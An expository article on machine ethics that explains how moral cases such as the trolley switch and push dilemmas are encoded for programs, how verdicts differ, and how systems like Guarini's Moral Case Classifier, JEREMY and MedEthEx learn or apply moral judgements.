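# How moral cases are encoded for machines and how machine moral verdicts are tested

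## What a moral case contains and what a machine is asked to say about it

Machine ethics is the study of how computer programs can make moral judgements, or reproduce the ones people make. Such a program receives a moral case, which is a description of someone doing or failing to do something, and returns a verdict, such as "permissible" or "very wrong". The case's encoding is the form in which the program receives it. Researchers have used rows of numbers, logical formulas and, more recently, plain paragraphs fed to language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text). The choice of encoding matters because a program cannot respond to a fact that the encoding cannot represent.

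Two stories from the philosophical literature show how much a moral case can contain. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Jill diverts it onto a side track, where it kills Jack. In the push case, there is no side track. Jill pushes Jack in front of the trolley, which kills him, and his body stops it before it reaches the five. People tend to accept what Jill does in the switch case and to reject it, or at least accept it less often, in the push case. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports that acceptance was higher for the switch case than for the push case in every country studied.

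### The parts of a case

One person dies and five live either way, so the difference has to lie somewhere else in the description.

| Part | Switch case | Push case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Jill | Jill |
| People affected | Jack and the five | Jack and the five |
| Action | Diverting the trolley | Pushing Jack |
| Motive | To save the five | To save the five |
| Intention | To send the trolley elsewhere, foreseeing that it will hit Jack | To stop the trolley with Jack's body |
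| Consequence | Jack dies, the five live | Jack dies, the five live |
| Circumstances | A side track, with Jack on it | No side track, and Jack within reach |

Four of the seven rows match, so a program that receives only those four cannot distinguish the two cases and must give both the same verdict. The other three rows do not isolate a single cause of the difference either. Awad and colleagues point out that Jack's death is a side effect of switching and a means in pushing, but that pushing also requires personal force against him, while switching does not.

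Jill could also have stood by and let the five die, which would put an omission in the action row and change at least one other row. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that the distinction between acts and omissions affects moral judgement mainly because people see the person who acts as the cause of the harm, whereas the distinction between means and side effects affects it mainly through what people think the agent intends.

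In everyday speech, people often use "intention" and "motive" to mean the same thing. Here, an intention is what the agent sets out to bring about, including the steps she plans to take, and a motive is her reason for wanting it. Jill intends to put Jack in front of the trolley, and her motive is to rescue five people. If she pushed him because she hated him, her intention would be the same but her motive would be different. Courts care a great deal about intention, which Young and Saxe (2011) call the difference between murder and manslaughter. Motive has its own effect on people's judgments. *Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke in which a driver speeds and causes an accident. Some participants learned that he was hurrying to hide cocaine, others that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary gift. The act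 and the accident were the same, but participants inferred from the driver's motive that he was more reckless or selfish when he was hiding cocaine.

Intention is the hardest row to fill in. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) sets out a standard philosophical definition, on which an action is intentional when the agent both wants and foresees its outcome. A stricter definition also requires the outcome to come about by the means the agent planned. Neither quite settles the push case, because Jill wants Jack's body on the track but does not want him dead. She would be delighted if he stopped the trolley and walked away. Whoever writes the case down must decide whether to include "Jill intends Jack's death". That decision can matter a good deal, since the doctrine of double effect permits some harms as foreseen side effects that it forbids as means.

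Circumstances are everything else that bears on the judgement, and they have no natural limit. A single added fact can reverse the judgement. In *Moral Judgments*, a review by the psychologist Bertram Malle (2021), a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. Most facts make no difference. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) observe in *Discerning What Matters* that people who come across an injured stranger attend to the injury at once and ignore the day of the week and the lighting. In a written case, somebody has already done this sorting and left out the facts that seemed irrelevant.

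### Kinds of verdict

Even when the description of the switch case is complete, a machine can be asked several distinct questions about it. It can be asked whether it is permissible to divert the trolley, how wrong diverting it was on a scale from one to seven, whether Jill should divert it or leave it, and how much blame she deserves.

Malle argues that moral judgements differ in kind. Some simply evaluate something as good or bad. Norm judgements, such as "permissible" or "forbidden", usually concern an act that nobody has performed yet. Wrongness judgements concern a past intentional act and take in the agent's reasons. Blame attaches to the person and covers accidents too, so people who assign it also consider what she caused and what she could have prevented. Malle cites an experiment on the switch case in which 65% of one group said that switching was permissible. If "wrong" were just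 the opposite of "permissible", about 35% of a second group, told that the protagonist had switched, should have called it wrong, but 49% did.

The experiment changed both the word in the question and whether the act had already happened, so it cannot show that the word alone caused the difference. Other studies have found almost no difference between ratings of "wrong", "impermissible" and "blameworthy". Malle speculates that those studies blurred the distinction by asking every question about finished acts and using only rating scales, and calls for a fuller comparison.

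There is better evidence that blame differs from wrongness. Cushman begins with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who both lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet in Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. To test which facts affect each judgement, Cushman wrote cases in which belief, desire and consequence varied independently. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The eight versions vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the hand gets burned or escapes because the partner happens to let go. Cushman repeated this design in eight settings. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much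 blame the agent deserved.

Jenny's beliefs accounted for 62% of the variation in wrongness ratings, her desires for 21%, and whether anyone got hurt for only 3%. For blame, the figures were 50%, 13% and 22%. So if Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, people judge her action almost as wrong as if she had succeeded, but they blame her noticeably less.

Judgements of character can differ from all of these. Kupfer and colleagues report that people who thought it right to kill one person to save others still thought badly of someone who *wanted* to do the killing.

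A verdict is therefore hard to interpret without the question that produced it, which makes it difficult to compare programs. A program trained on answers about wrongness will look mistaken when tested on blame, even if it learned those answers perfectly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that all but one elicit verdicts, in formats that include right-or-wrong choices, rating scales, multiple options and free text.

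### Written rules and learned patterns

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each case one of a fixed set of verdicts. It works on features, which are the separate pieces of information that the encoding can express, such as whether someone dies or whether the agent used force.

In a rule-based classifier, a person writes the procedure. A rule might output "impermissible" if the agent kills someone as a means to her end, and "permissible" otherwise. This gives the usual answers to the switch and push cases, but it would also output "permissible" if Jill diverted the trolley onto Jack to save her hat. The designer can see why the program got that case wrong and add a condition about what the killing is for.

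A learned classifier starts from examples, each labelled with the verdict that the program ought to give. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels, without anyone writing down a moral rule. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, in a paper in the journal *Topoi*, trained a small neural network on 59 short cases about Jack and Jill, labelled 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible, and tested it on 267 others. Separate test cases are essential because a program could get every training case right by memorising the answers. Unlike the facts in a case, the labels have to come from somebody, such as a designer, an expert or a crowd of paid volunteers, and any errors in them carry over to the program.

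Rules fail when they are too general for an unusual case. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against cutting in line. A deli customer who drops his spoon can probably fetch a clean one without queueing again, but a program with only the rule "no cutting in line" would stop him. Learned classifiers instead fail when an unusual case doesn't resemble anything in their training data.

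### Three aims

People who build these programs want different things from them, and a program can succeed by one measure while failing by another.

The most modest aim is to predict people's moral judgments. A program succeeds if its answers match people's on new cases, however it produces those answers. When the question is whether switching is permissible, a good predictor outputs "yes" or, better, estimates that about 65% of the people in Malle's example would say yes.

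Modelling how people judge is harder. The model has to reach its verdicts through the considerations that move people, so its answers should change when, and only when, theirs do. If a model's verdicts about wrongness depended heavily on whether Jenny's partner let go in time, it would have failed as a model, however well it scored overall. The queue study had this aim. Its 301 participants judged whether each person could cut in line, and they also estimated how long the line would have to wait, how much the person would gain, and what would happen if everyone were free to do the same. The researchers then built a model that links features of the scene to those estimates and the estimates to the judgement. They call this descriptive ethics, an account of what people think is right or wrong rather than what actually is.

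The third aim is to judge correctly. Agreement with people cannot be the only measure of success, because people may be mistaken. Kilov and colleagues compare this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. It would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. The comparison holds only up to a point, because arithmetic has an agreed way of checking answers without asking more people, and morality has no method as clear.

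One response is to examine a program's reasons as well as its answers. Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kilov and colleagues break competence into steps that an examiner can score separately: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing when more information is needed. Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most complicated cases have a single correct answer. They would count a program as successful if its verdicts fell within a reasonable range, if it could justify them and treated similar cases alike, and if its mistakes were reasonable. Yet 52 of the 69 papers in their survey compared the program's verdicts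 with some reference standard. If that standard is a set of human answers, the test measures how well the program predicts those answers, even if it was meant to show whether the program judges well. There is also disagreement about whose answers to use.

### Rules with and without exceptions

Whatever their aim, designers first face the question of what moral rules are like. Suppose Jack attacks Jill and she kills him in self-defence. Does the rule against killing mean that she did wrong?

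Guarini distinguishes two ways to read the rule that killing is wrong. As a total standard, it has no exceptions. If Jill killed someone, it follows that she did wrong, and no further fact about the case can change that conclusion. As a contributory standard, the rule makes killing count against an act without settling whether the act is wrong. Self-defence counts in the act's favour, and if it outweighs the killing, the act is permissible all things considered.

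A defender of total standards can amend the rule to "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, notes that people already accept that familiar principles need some such sharpening. But exceptions have their own exceptions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives as a chief motive for distrusting principles altogether. Perhaps Jill provoked the attack, or could easily have walked away. Total standards also cannot both hold when they conflict. If killing is always wrong and defending one's life is always right, Jill's act is both wrong and right, so one of the rules must be rejected. Contributory standards can both hold when they conflict, but they need some other method to weigh them against each other. On a strong version, each feature has a fixed weight. Guarini prefers a weaker version, on which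 a feature's weight can vary from case to case but it always counts in the same direction, for or against an act.

Particularists also give up the fixed direction. They hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, because what a feature counts for can change with its context. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the opposite side. In Jill's case, the killing might not count against her at all, rather than counting against her and being outweighed by self-defence. A particularist and a believer in contributory standards can both call the act permissible, so nobody could tell from the verdict alone which view each holds.

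Different views of moral standards call for different encodings. With a total standard, the encoding needs only enough features to show whether the rule applies. With contributory standards, it needs every feature that carries weight and some way of combining them. If the particularists are right, no fixed list of features is safe, because any omitted circumstance might change how the others count. Dancy has suggested that artificial neural networks could help explain how people learn right from wrong without moral rules, and Guarini uses his network of Jack and Jill cases to examine that suggestion.

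## Encoding a case as agent, action, motive and consequence

Guarini's first network of this kind learned from only 22 cases. Examples in Wallach's *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007) include "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved", labeled permissible, and "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money", labeled impermissible. The network then sorted 38 further cases fairly well.

Most cases appeared in two forms, one with Jack as the killer and one with Jill. Wallach reports that without exact matching, the network could pick up a bias for or against one sex. If Jack did most of the killing for money in the training cases and Jill did most of the killing that saves lives, the killer's name would predict the label almost as well as the outcome does, and training would put some weight on it. Matched pairs prevent this because each name occurs equally often with each label. Wallach leaves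 open whether larger training sets would remove such biases on their own. Matching depends on the designer having already made the moral judgement, though an easy one, that it shouldn't matter whether the killer is Jack or Jill.

The network also could not state a principle or give a rationale for any of its verdicts. Guarini thought that more fully developed artificial moral agents would need to do so.

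### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini's later network, the Moral Case Classifier, has a vocabulary of 18 phrases: two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The motives include "to make money", "out of revenge" and "in self defense", and the consequences include "the lives of many innocents are saved". *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) sets out the required order of the phrases: agent, action, agent, then any motives, then any consequences. The second agent is the person who dies.

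The network has 57 units, each of which holds a number. Eight input units receive one phrase at a time, as a list of eight numbers. Twenty-four hidden units combine those numbers into an internal record of the case, 24 context units keep a copy of that record while the next phrase comes in, and a single output unit gives the verdict. In the standard notation for networks of this type, the hidden values after phrase *t* are

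h(t) = f(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1)),

where x(t) is the phrase, h(t−1) is the copy in the context units, W and U are the weights that training adjusts, and f is a function that keeps the values within bounds. A further set of weights turns h(t) into the output.

Guarini labelled "Jill kills Jack to make money" −1, for impermissible. The network first receives the vector for "Jill" and copies the resulting values of its 24 hidden units to the context units. It then receives the vector for "kills", which the hidden units combine with the copied values, so their new values depend on both phrases. The network processes "Jack" and "to make money" in the same way. The output unit computes its verdict from the final 24 hidden values, which depend on the entire sequence.

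Without the context units, the verdict would depend on the last phrase alone. A network that received all the phrases at once, as an unordered set, could not distinguish "Jill kills Jack" from "Jack kills Jill". But when a network reads the phrases in sequence, their order can affect the verdict even where it should not. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared a network that had such order effects with one that did not, and found that the first had advantages in learning and in tolerating noise.

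### Labelling a case before it is complete

Guarini tried two ways of training. In what he calls straight training, the target output is 0 until the network has received the last phrase, when it becomes the case's label. In subcase training, the target is a verdict on the part of the case received so far. The table compares the two methods for one case, with illustrative labels for the partial cases.

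| Phrase just added | Target in straight training | Target in subcase training |
|---|---|---|
| Jill | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | 0 | −1 |
| in self-defence | 0 | 1 |
| the lives of many innocents are saved | 1 | 1 |

Some networks that could not learn the cases by straight training learned them by subcase training. Where both methods worked, subcase training was always faster.

The likely explanation is that subcase training corrects the network at the phrase that changes the verdict. In straight training, the target is 0 after both "Jill kills Jack" and "Jill allows Jack to die", so nothing at that stage trains the hidden units to preserve the difference between killing and allowing to die, although the final verdict may depend on it. When the label comes, a single correction has to account for every phrase in the case. In subcase training, the target changes from −1 to 1 when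 "in self-defence" is entered, which ties the change to that phrase. Subcase training also gets many more labels from the same 59 training cases.

But people have to supply those labels, and the labels are not morally neutral. Anyone who labels "Jill kills Jack" impermissible without knowing why she did it assumes that killing is wrong unless something else makes it right. Guarini and Dancy disagree about something close to this assumption.

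### What the vocabulary can express

Assume that the two agents are always different people. There are two ways to assign the roles and two actions. With at most one motive, the motive slot has seven possible states (six motives or none), and with at most one consequence, the consequence slot has nine. The vocabulary can therefore state

2 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 252

cases of this simple kind. Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases, 326 in all. If they are all different, at least 74 of them must contain several motives or several consequences. The network does accept such cases, and if any combination of motives and consequences may occur, the total rises to 2 × 2 × 2⁶ × 2⁸, or 65,536, though some of these would make little sense. The training set covers fewer than one in a thousand.

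Large as that number is, it does not include separate entries for the switch case and the push case. The nearest Guarini's vocabulary comes to the switch case is:

*Jill, kills, Jack, to defend the innocent, the lives of many innocents are saved.*

The nearest it comes to the push case is:

*Jill, kills, Jack, to defend the innocent, the lives of many innocents are saved.*

Whether Jill diverts a trolley onto Jack or shoves him in front of it, the action is encoded as "kills". The motive slot holds her reason for acting, but no slot holds her plan, so the encoding loses the difference between foreseeing Jack's death and using his body to stop the trolley. It also omits the side track and the number of people saved, leaving only what the two cases have in common.

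Since the inputs are identical, the hidden values and verdicts must be identical too, whatever the weights. More training would not help. If a designer labelled the switch case 1 and the push case −1, the network would have two targets for the same input, and the usual training methods would move its output to somewhere between them. A designer could get different verdicts by entering the switch case as "allows to die", but then the designer, not the network, would have made the moral distinction. The vocabulary also cannot describe what happens if Jill stands by, because the five people on the track are neither Jack nor Jill.

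Adding phrases to the vocabulary would fix this pair. Guarini also considers a harder problem, in which the description lacks a concept that nobody has thought to include. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no phrase in common, but someone who has learned the concept of autonomy may suddenly see both as violations of it. The network could acquire the concept by retraining on new descriptions of all the relevant cases, but that would be slow, and people can change their views abruptly. Guarini instead suggests using a separate system to infer whether autonomy is at stake and add this to the description, then briefly training the classifier further. He admits that the proposal is sketchy. It would also leave much of the moral judgement to the separate system, which would have to recognise a violation of autonomy in a story that never uses the word.

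### Two cases that are alike but get different verdicts

Guarini built the classifier to study how people reason by analogy. In ethics and law, people often argue from a case they agree on to a disputed one. The legal scholar Scott Brewer called theorists "mystics" if they thought such arguments could work without deducing the answer from an exceptionless rule. Guarini wanted a non-mystical account of similarity that needed no such rule.

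Guarini's main example comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape may have an abortion. A common reply is that disconnecting yourself allows someone to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini chose labels that fit this reply. He labelled allowing someone to die as permissible when this frees the agent from an imposed burden, but killing someone as impermissible even when it has the same consequence.

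Some people who start with this pair of views give it up when they hear Thomson's argument, because on reflection they find that the cases they had judged differently are alike. Guarini looked for cases that the network also judged differently but treated as alike.

To do so, he examined the 24 hidden values that the network computes for each complete case. These values place the case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, and the distance between points can serve as a measure of similarity. Some other programs find similar cases by searching a store of past decisions. Here nobody specified which cases were alike, and the distances were a by-product of the network learning to sort them.

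To visualise the 24-dimensional points, Guarini used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction in which the points differ most, then the direction in which they differ next most, and so on. Along the first direction, all the impermissible cases lay on one side of zero and all the permissible cases on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case further towards the impermissible side, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side.

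In one case, which Guarini calls C, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The case represents an abortion after rape in a very difficult pregnancy, with Jack as the fetus. The network classified C as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to. But when he measured how far C lay from the centres of the permissible and impermissible groups, it was closer to the permissible one.

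The measure he used is called Mahalanobis distance, and it allows for how spread out a group is. Suppose C lies 8 units from the centre of group A and 8 units from the centre of group B, in opposite directions. By ordinary distance it is equally close to both. But if the members of A typically lie about 4 units from their centre along that line, and those of B only about 1 unit, C would be an unremarkable member of A and a very strange member of B. Dividing by the spread gives distances of 2 and 8. For many dimensions at once, the formula is

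D = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)],

where x is the case, m is the centre of the group, and S is a table of how much the group varies in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

Guarini thinks the verdict doesn't match the distance because the network weighs the same features twice. The weights leading into the hidden units determine where C sits in the space, and there freedom from the burden outweighs the killing. The weights leading to the output then reverse that balance. In his view, each feature keeps its direction throughout and only its strength changes.

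A simpler explanation is that the output unit combines the 24 hidden values into one number, and so in effect separates the cases along a single direction, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses all 24 dimensions. C could resemble the permissible cases in most respects and still fall on the impermissible side along that direction, without any feature changing strength between the two stages.

It is also unclear how much of the resemblance is moral. Replacing "kills" with "allows to die" makes C permissible and leaves every other phrase unchanged. A network that builds its record phrase by phrase may well put two such cases near each other simply because they share most of their wording. The permissible cases might also be more spread out, which would make them closer to almost everything by this measure. Repeating the measurement on an untrained network with random weights would help show how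 much of the resemblance comes from learning the verdicts. Guarini is not committed to Mahalanobis distance, and he knew of no experiments testing which measure best matches people's sense of moral similarity.

### The argument for contributory standards

Guarini uses these results to defend the weaker form of contributory standards, which fixes whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how strongly. He is arguing against the view that killing to escape a burden counts against an act as an indivisible whole, so that it makes no sense to ask what the killing and the freedom each contribute.

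He tested the two parts separately. When he gave the network only "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, it classified the case as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a vector the network had never received in training, as a sort of blank, to make "Jill ___ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classified this case as permissible. So the killing seems to count against permissibility and the freedom in favor of it, with the killing outweighing the freedom when both are present.

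One passage in the paper describes the combined verdict as permissible, but the case counts contradict this. Four training cases and 33 test cases combined killing with freedom from a burden, and the network classified all 37 as impermissible. Another 4 training cases and 33 test cases combined allowing to die with freedom from a burden, and the network classified all 37 as permissible. Guarini cites the equal numbers to rule out the suggestion that C lies near the permissible cases merely because freedom from a burden appears more often among them.

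His main argument is about how the cases are arranged as a whole. If killing to escape a burden were indivisible, it would be hard to explain why adding a killing reliably moves a case one way and adding freedom from a burden moves it back. It would be equally hard to explain why C lies nearer the permissible cases than killings for money or revenge do. Anyone who explains C's position by the effect of the freedom has to admit that the freedom contributes something of its own.

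This is a good argument against indivisible wholes, but the test with the bare killing is weaker evidence than it looks. Guarini says that he never directly trained the network on cases like "Jill kills Jack", and every complete training case did have at least one motive or consequence. But subcase training also supplies verdicts on partial cases, and "Jill kills Jack" is the opening of many of them. If those openings were labelled −1, the network's verdict on the bare killing only reproduces a label from its training.

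### Dancy's particularism

Dancy accepts that a case can be divided into features that count for and against an act, and denies only that each feature must always count the same way. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I believe I have taken a drug that swaps red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. The appearance is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one that something stronger outweighs. Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour when the law interferes in private life and breaking it would be a protest.

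A generalist has to explain how anyone could know from one case that a feature will count the same way in all others. The usual method is to imagine the feature on its own and ask which way it would count. Dancy objects that this is like judging a footballer's contribution to today's win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field. Some features also give us reasons only when other conditions hold. For example, a promise may give me no reason to act if I cannot keep it.

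Guarini accepts part of this objection and revises the test. He separates the features that count for or against an act from the conditions that determine whether such a feature counts at all, and from those that only make it count more or less. Planning a killing in advance makes a bank robber's crime worse. In a war of self-defence, careful planning might make the killing less bad by keeping it under control. In both situations killing still counts against the act, and planning changes only how strongly. The revised test removes the other features that count for or against the act but keeps the conditions that determine whether a feature counts. Guarini concedes that this works only if nothing belongs to both of these groups. The test would fail, for example, if saving lives could both favour an act and stop killing from counting against it.

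Guarini uses three versions of a story to argue that killing still counts against an act that saves many lives. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and many people are trapped behind him. To get out, they must kill him in the first version, wound him gravely in the second, and just ask him to make an effort in the third. Killing him is more like wounding him than like asking him, and Guarini argues that we could not explain why if saving so many lives reduced the moral weight of killing to zero. The comparison seems right, but it shows only that killing still counts against the act in this story. Dancy can agree with that, because his claim is that killing need not do so in every story.

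### Learning without principles

Particularists and generalists disagree most sharply over learning. Critics of particularism say that people could not learn moral concepts from examples unless the examples were similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. Dancy rejected that inference in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). Guarini says that Dancy also made his suggestion about neural networks in that paper.

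Guarini replies that a learner has to carry something over from old cases to new ones. If killing had no tendency to count either way until we knew the rest of the case, a learner could only memorise a verdict for each combination of features, and could not judge a new combination. Dancy's considered view avoids this by giving features a default direction that particular circumstances can reverse. He says a feature's effect needs explaining only when it departs from the default. Guarini objects that colleagues often ask him to explain why killing *still* counts against the act in the cave, although that is its default. But what puzzles colleagues is separate from what makes something a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) treats the default as a fact about the features themselves, and Guarini's objection does not apply to that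 reading. On that reading, nothing further has to make pain bad, but something must explain any case in which it isn't.

Dancy gives another answer, which doesn't rely on fixed defaults. He says an experienced judge knows the range of contributions a feature can make, much as a fluent speaker knows the many uses of "and", from "two and two make four" to "And what do you think you are doing?" The judge knows from experience what to look out for, but this knowledge doesn't determine the result.

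Presumably, the contribution a feature makes in a new case depends on the other features. If it depends on them in a regular way, a generalist can state the regularity as a principle with conditions attached. The same encyclopedia entry reports this as a standard reply, on which reasons may vary with context but the pattern of variation can still be codified. Particularists doubt that anyone could complete the list of conditions. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) requires a standard to be "surveyable", meaning short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes would fail, and he suspects that even one volume would be too long. Part of the dispute is therefore whether the full list of conditions is short enough to use.

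### How much a small network can settle

The Moral Case Classifier could not have refuted Dancy, because its labels came from Guarini. In Guarini's cases, self-defence always counts in favour of an act and revenge always counts against it. A network that learns such labels well will therefore have features that always push its verdict in the same direction.

A network with hidden units could also have learned the opposite pattern. Suppose a designer took Dancy's remark about the law and labelled illegal acts impermissible, except where the law was oppressive, in which case breaking it was permissible and obeying it was not. Whether illegality counted for or against an act would then depend on a second feature. Computer scientists call this an exclusive-or pattern, a textbook example of a pattern that a network can learn only if it has hidden units. If the network applied the pattern correctly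 to new cases, a particularist could say that illegality doesn't always count the same way, a generalist could say that the network had learned a slightly longer principle, and training more networks of the same type would not settle the disagreement.

Guarini's network shows that a system can learn to sort new cases, and arrange them by degree of similarity, without being given a moral rule, which lends some support to Dancy's suggestion. It also shows that a network can learn to treat features in a regular way without containing a sentence that states the regularity. Guarini calls these regularities implicit standards and leaves it to another, more reflective system to put them into words. We can't determine from the hidden units whether an unstated tendency should count as a standard.

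Guarini calls the network a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation" and says it is almost certainly nothing like the brain. He defends toy models because they are precise enough to criticise, and because if our best ideas about good reasoning fail when somebody builds them, the ideas may be at fault. He also describes a possibility that would suit neither camp. Moral features might have strong general tendencies, without which nobody could learn morality, but the exceptions might be too numerous to list in any language. He does not claim that this is true of human morality, and sees no reason to think it true of his network. This possibility resembles the position of *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996), which placed moral reasons between the two extremes.

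The fixed vocabulary is a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Guarini built every case from a list of 18 phrases chosen before training began, and particularists distrust any such list. Graff (2024) argues that moral competence depends on an uncodified skill of noticing which features of a situation are relevant and how, and that people learn it within a shared way of life that machines lack. He distinguishes this view from particularism, since a person can need that skill and still use principles. He warns that systems that learn from examples may generalise from them in undesirable ways. The bias in Guarini's first network was a small example of this, and he could correct it by matching the cases because he knew which difference to look for.

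## Scoring a case on duties and attributes

Guarini's phrases record what happened but not how much. "Freedom from imposed burden" is the same phrase whether the burden lasts nine months or an afternoon. If someone supplies numbers to record the difference, a program can compare acts by arithmetic or by rule.

The simplest scheme follows Jeremy Bentham, who held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY that scores each possible act's effect on each person from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable). It multiplies each score by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on how likely the effect is, and adds up the products. Suppose we score each death as −2 and very likely, and ignore everything else. Diverting the trolley then totals −1.6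 and standing by totals −8, so JEREMY recommends diverting it. Pushing Jack also totals −1.6, so JEREMY recommends that too. Anderson and colleagues reject Bentham's theory for reasons like this, since it permits killing one person to save five.

Anderson and colleagues preferred the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, among them keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Ross's duties are therefore contributory standards, and he left people to judge by intuition which duty is weightier. Anderson and colleagues thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they built MedEthEx, a program that learns a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

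### One refusal in numbers

MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant to the choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy.

Each act receives a score on each duty. For nonmaleficence, +2 means the act will probably prevent severe harm, −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, and 0 means no harm is at stake. Beneficence has the same range and concerns the patient's quality of life. Autonomy takes only three values: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently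 free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, so he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure his infection. Without it he will probably die.

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
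| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The bottom row is all the information the learning program receives about the case. Negative numbers favour trying again and positive numbers favour accepting. Anderson and colleagues labelled accepting as correct, because a patient should control what happens to his own body.

Now suppose the same patient refuses the same antibiotic because he has heard a false rumour that it is unsafe. His decision rests on a mistake, so accepting it scores only +1 on autonomy. The bottom row becomes −4, −4, +2, and MedEthEx recommends trying again, based on the rule it learned.

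### Searching for a rule that fits

MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, set out the general form. Given background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, the program looks for a hypothesis H such that

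B ∪ H ⊨ E⁺ and B ∪ H ⊭ E⁻.

The background knowledge and the hypothesis together must imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. Dyoub and colleagues illustrate the search with a customer-service chatbot. After one example of a misleading claim about weight loss, the program adopts the rule that every answer is unethical. After an example of an acceptable answer backed by evidence, it narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence.

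For MedEthEx, an example is a row of differences between two acts. It is positive if the first act is preferable to the second. Swapping the acts reverses all the signs and produces a negative example, so the antibiotic case supplies both (−4, −4, 3) and (4, 4, −3). Anderson and colleagues entered three more cases:

- A patient refuses medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of an untrue rumour. The health worker should accept.
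- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give a few more months of life, having decided against all the evidence that there is no cancer. The health worker should try again.
- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently out of depression, and is resigned to life as an outcast. The health worker should try again.

The program learned four clauses from these. Each clause sets a minimum advantage for each duty, and one act is preferable to another if it meets every minimum in at least one clause.

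| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | At least 3 |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| 3 | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| 4 | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

When the patient refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds, accepting his refusal has an advantage of 3 on autonomy, which meets clause 1. Trying again has an advantage of −3 on autonomy, which is too low for any clause. When he refuses because of the rumour, trying again has advantages of 4, 4 and −2, which meet clauses 3 and 4. Accepting then has advantages of −4, −4 and 2, which meet no clause.

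Together, the clauses mean that the health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or give up a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues think this supports Ross, because a small harm is enough to justify a challenge but a small benefit is not.

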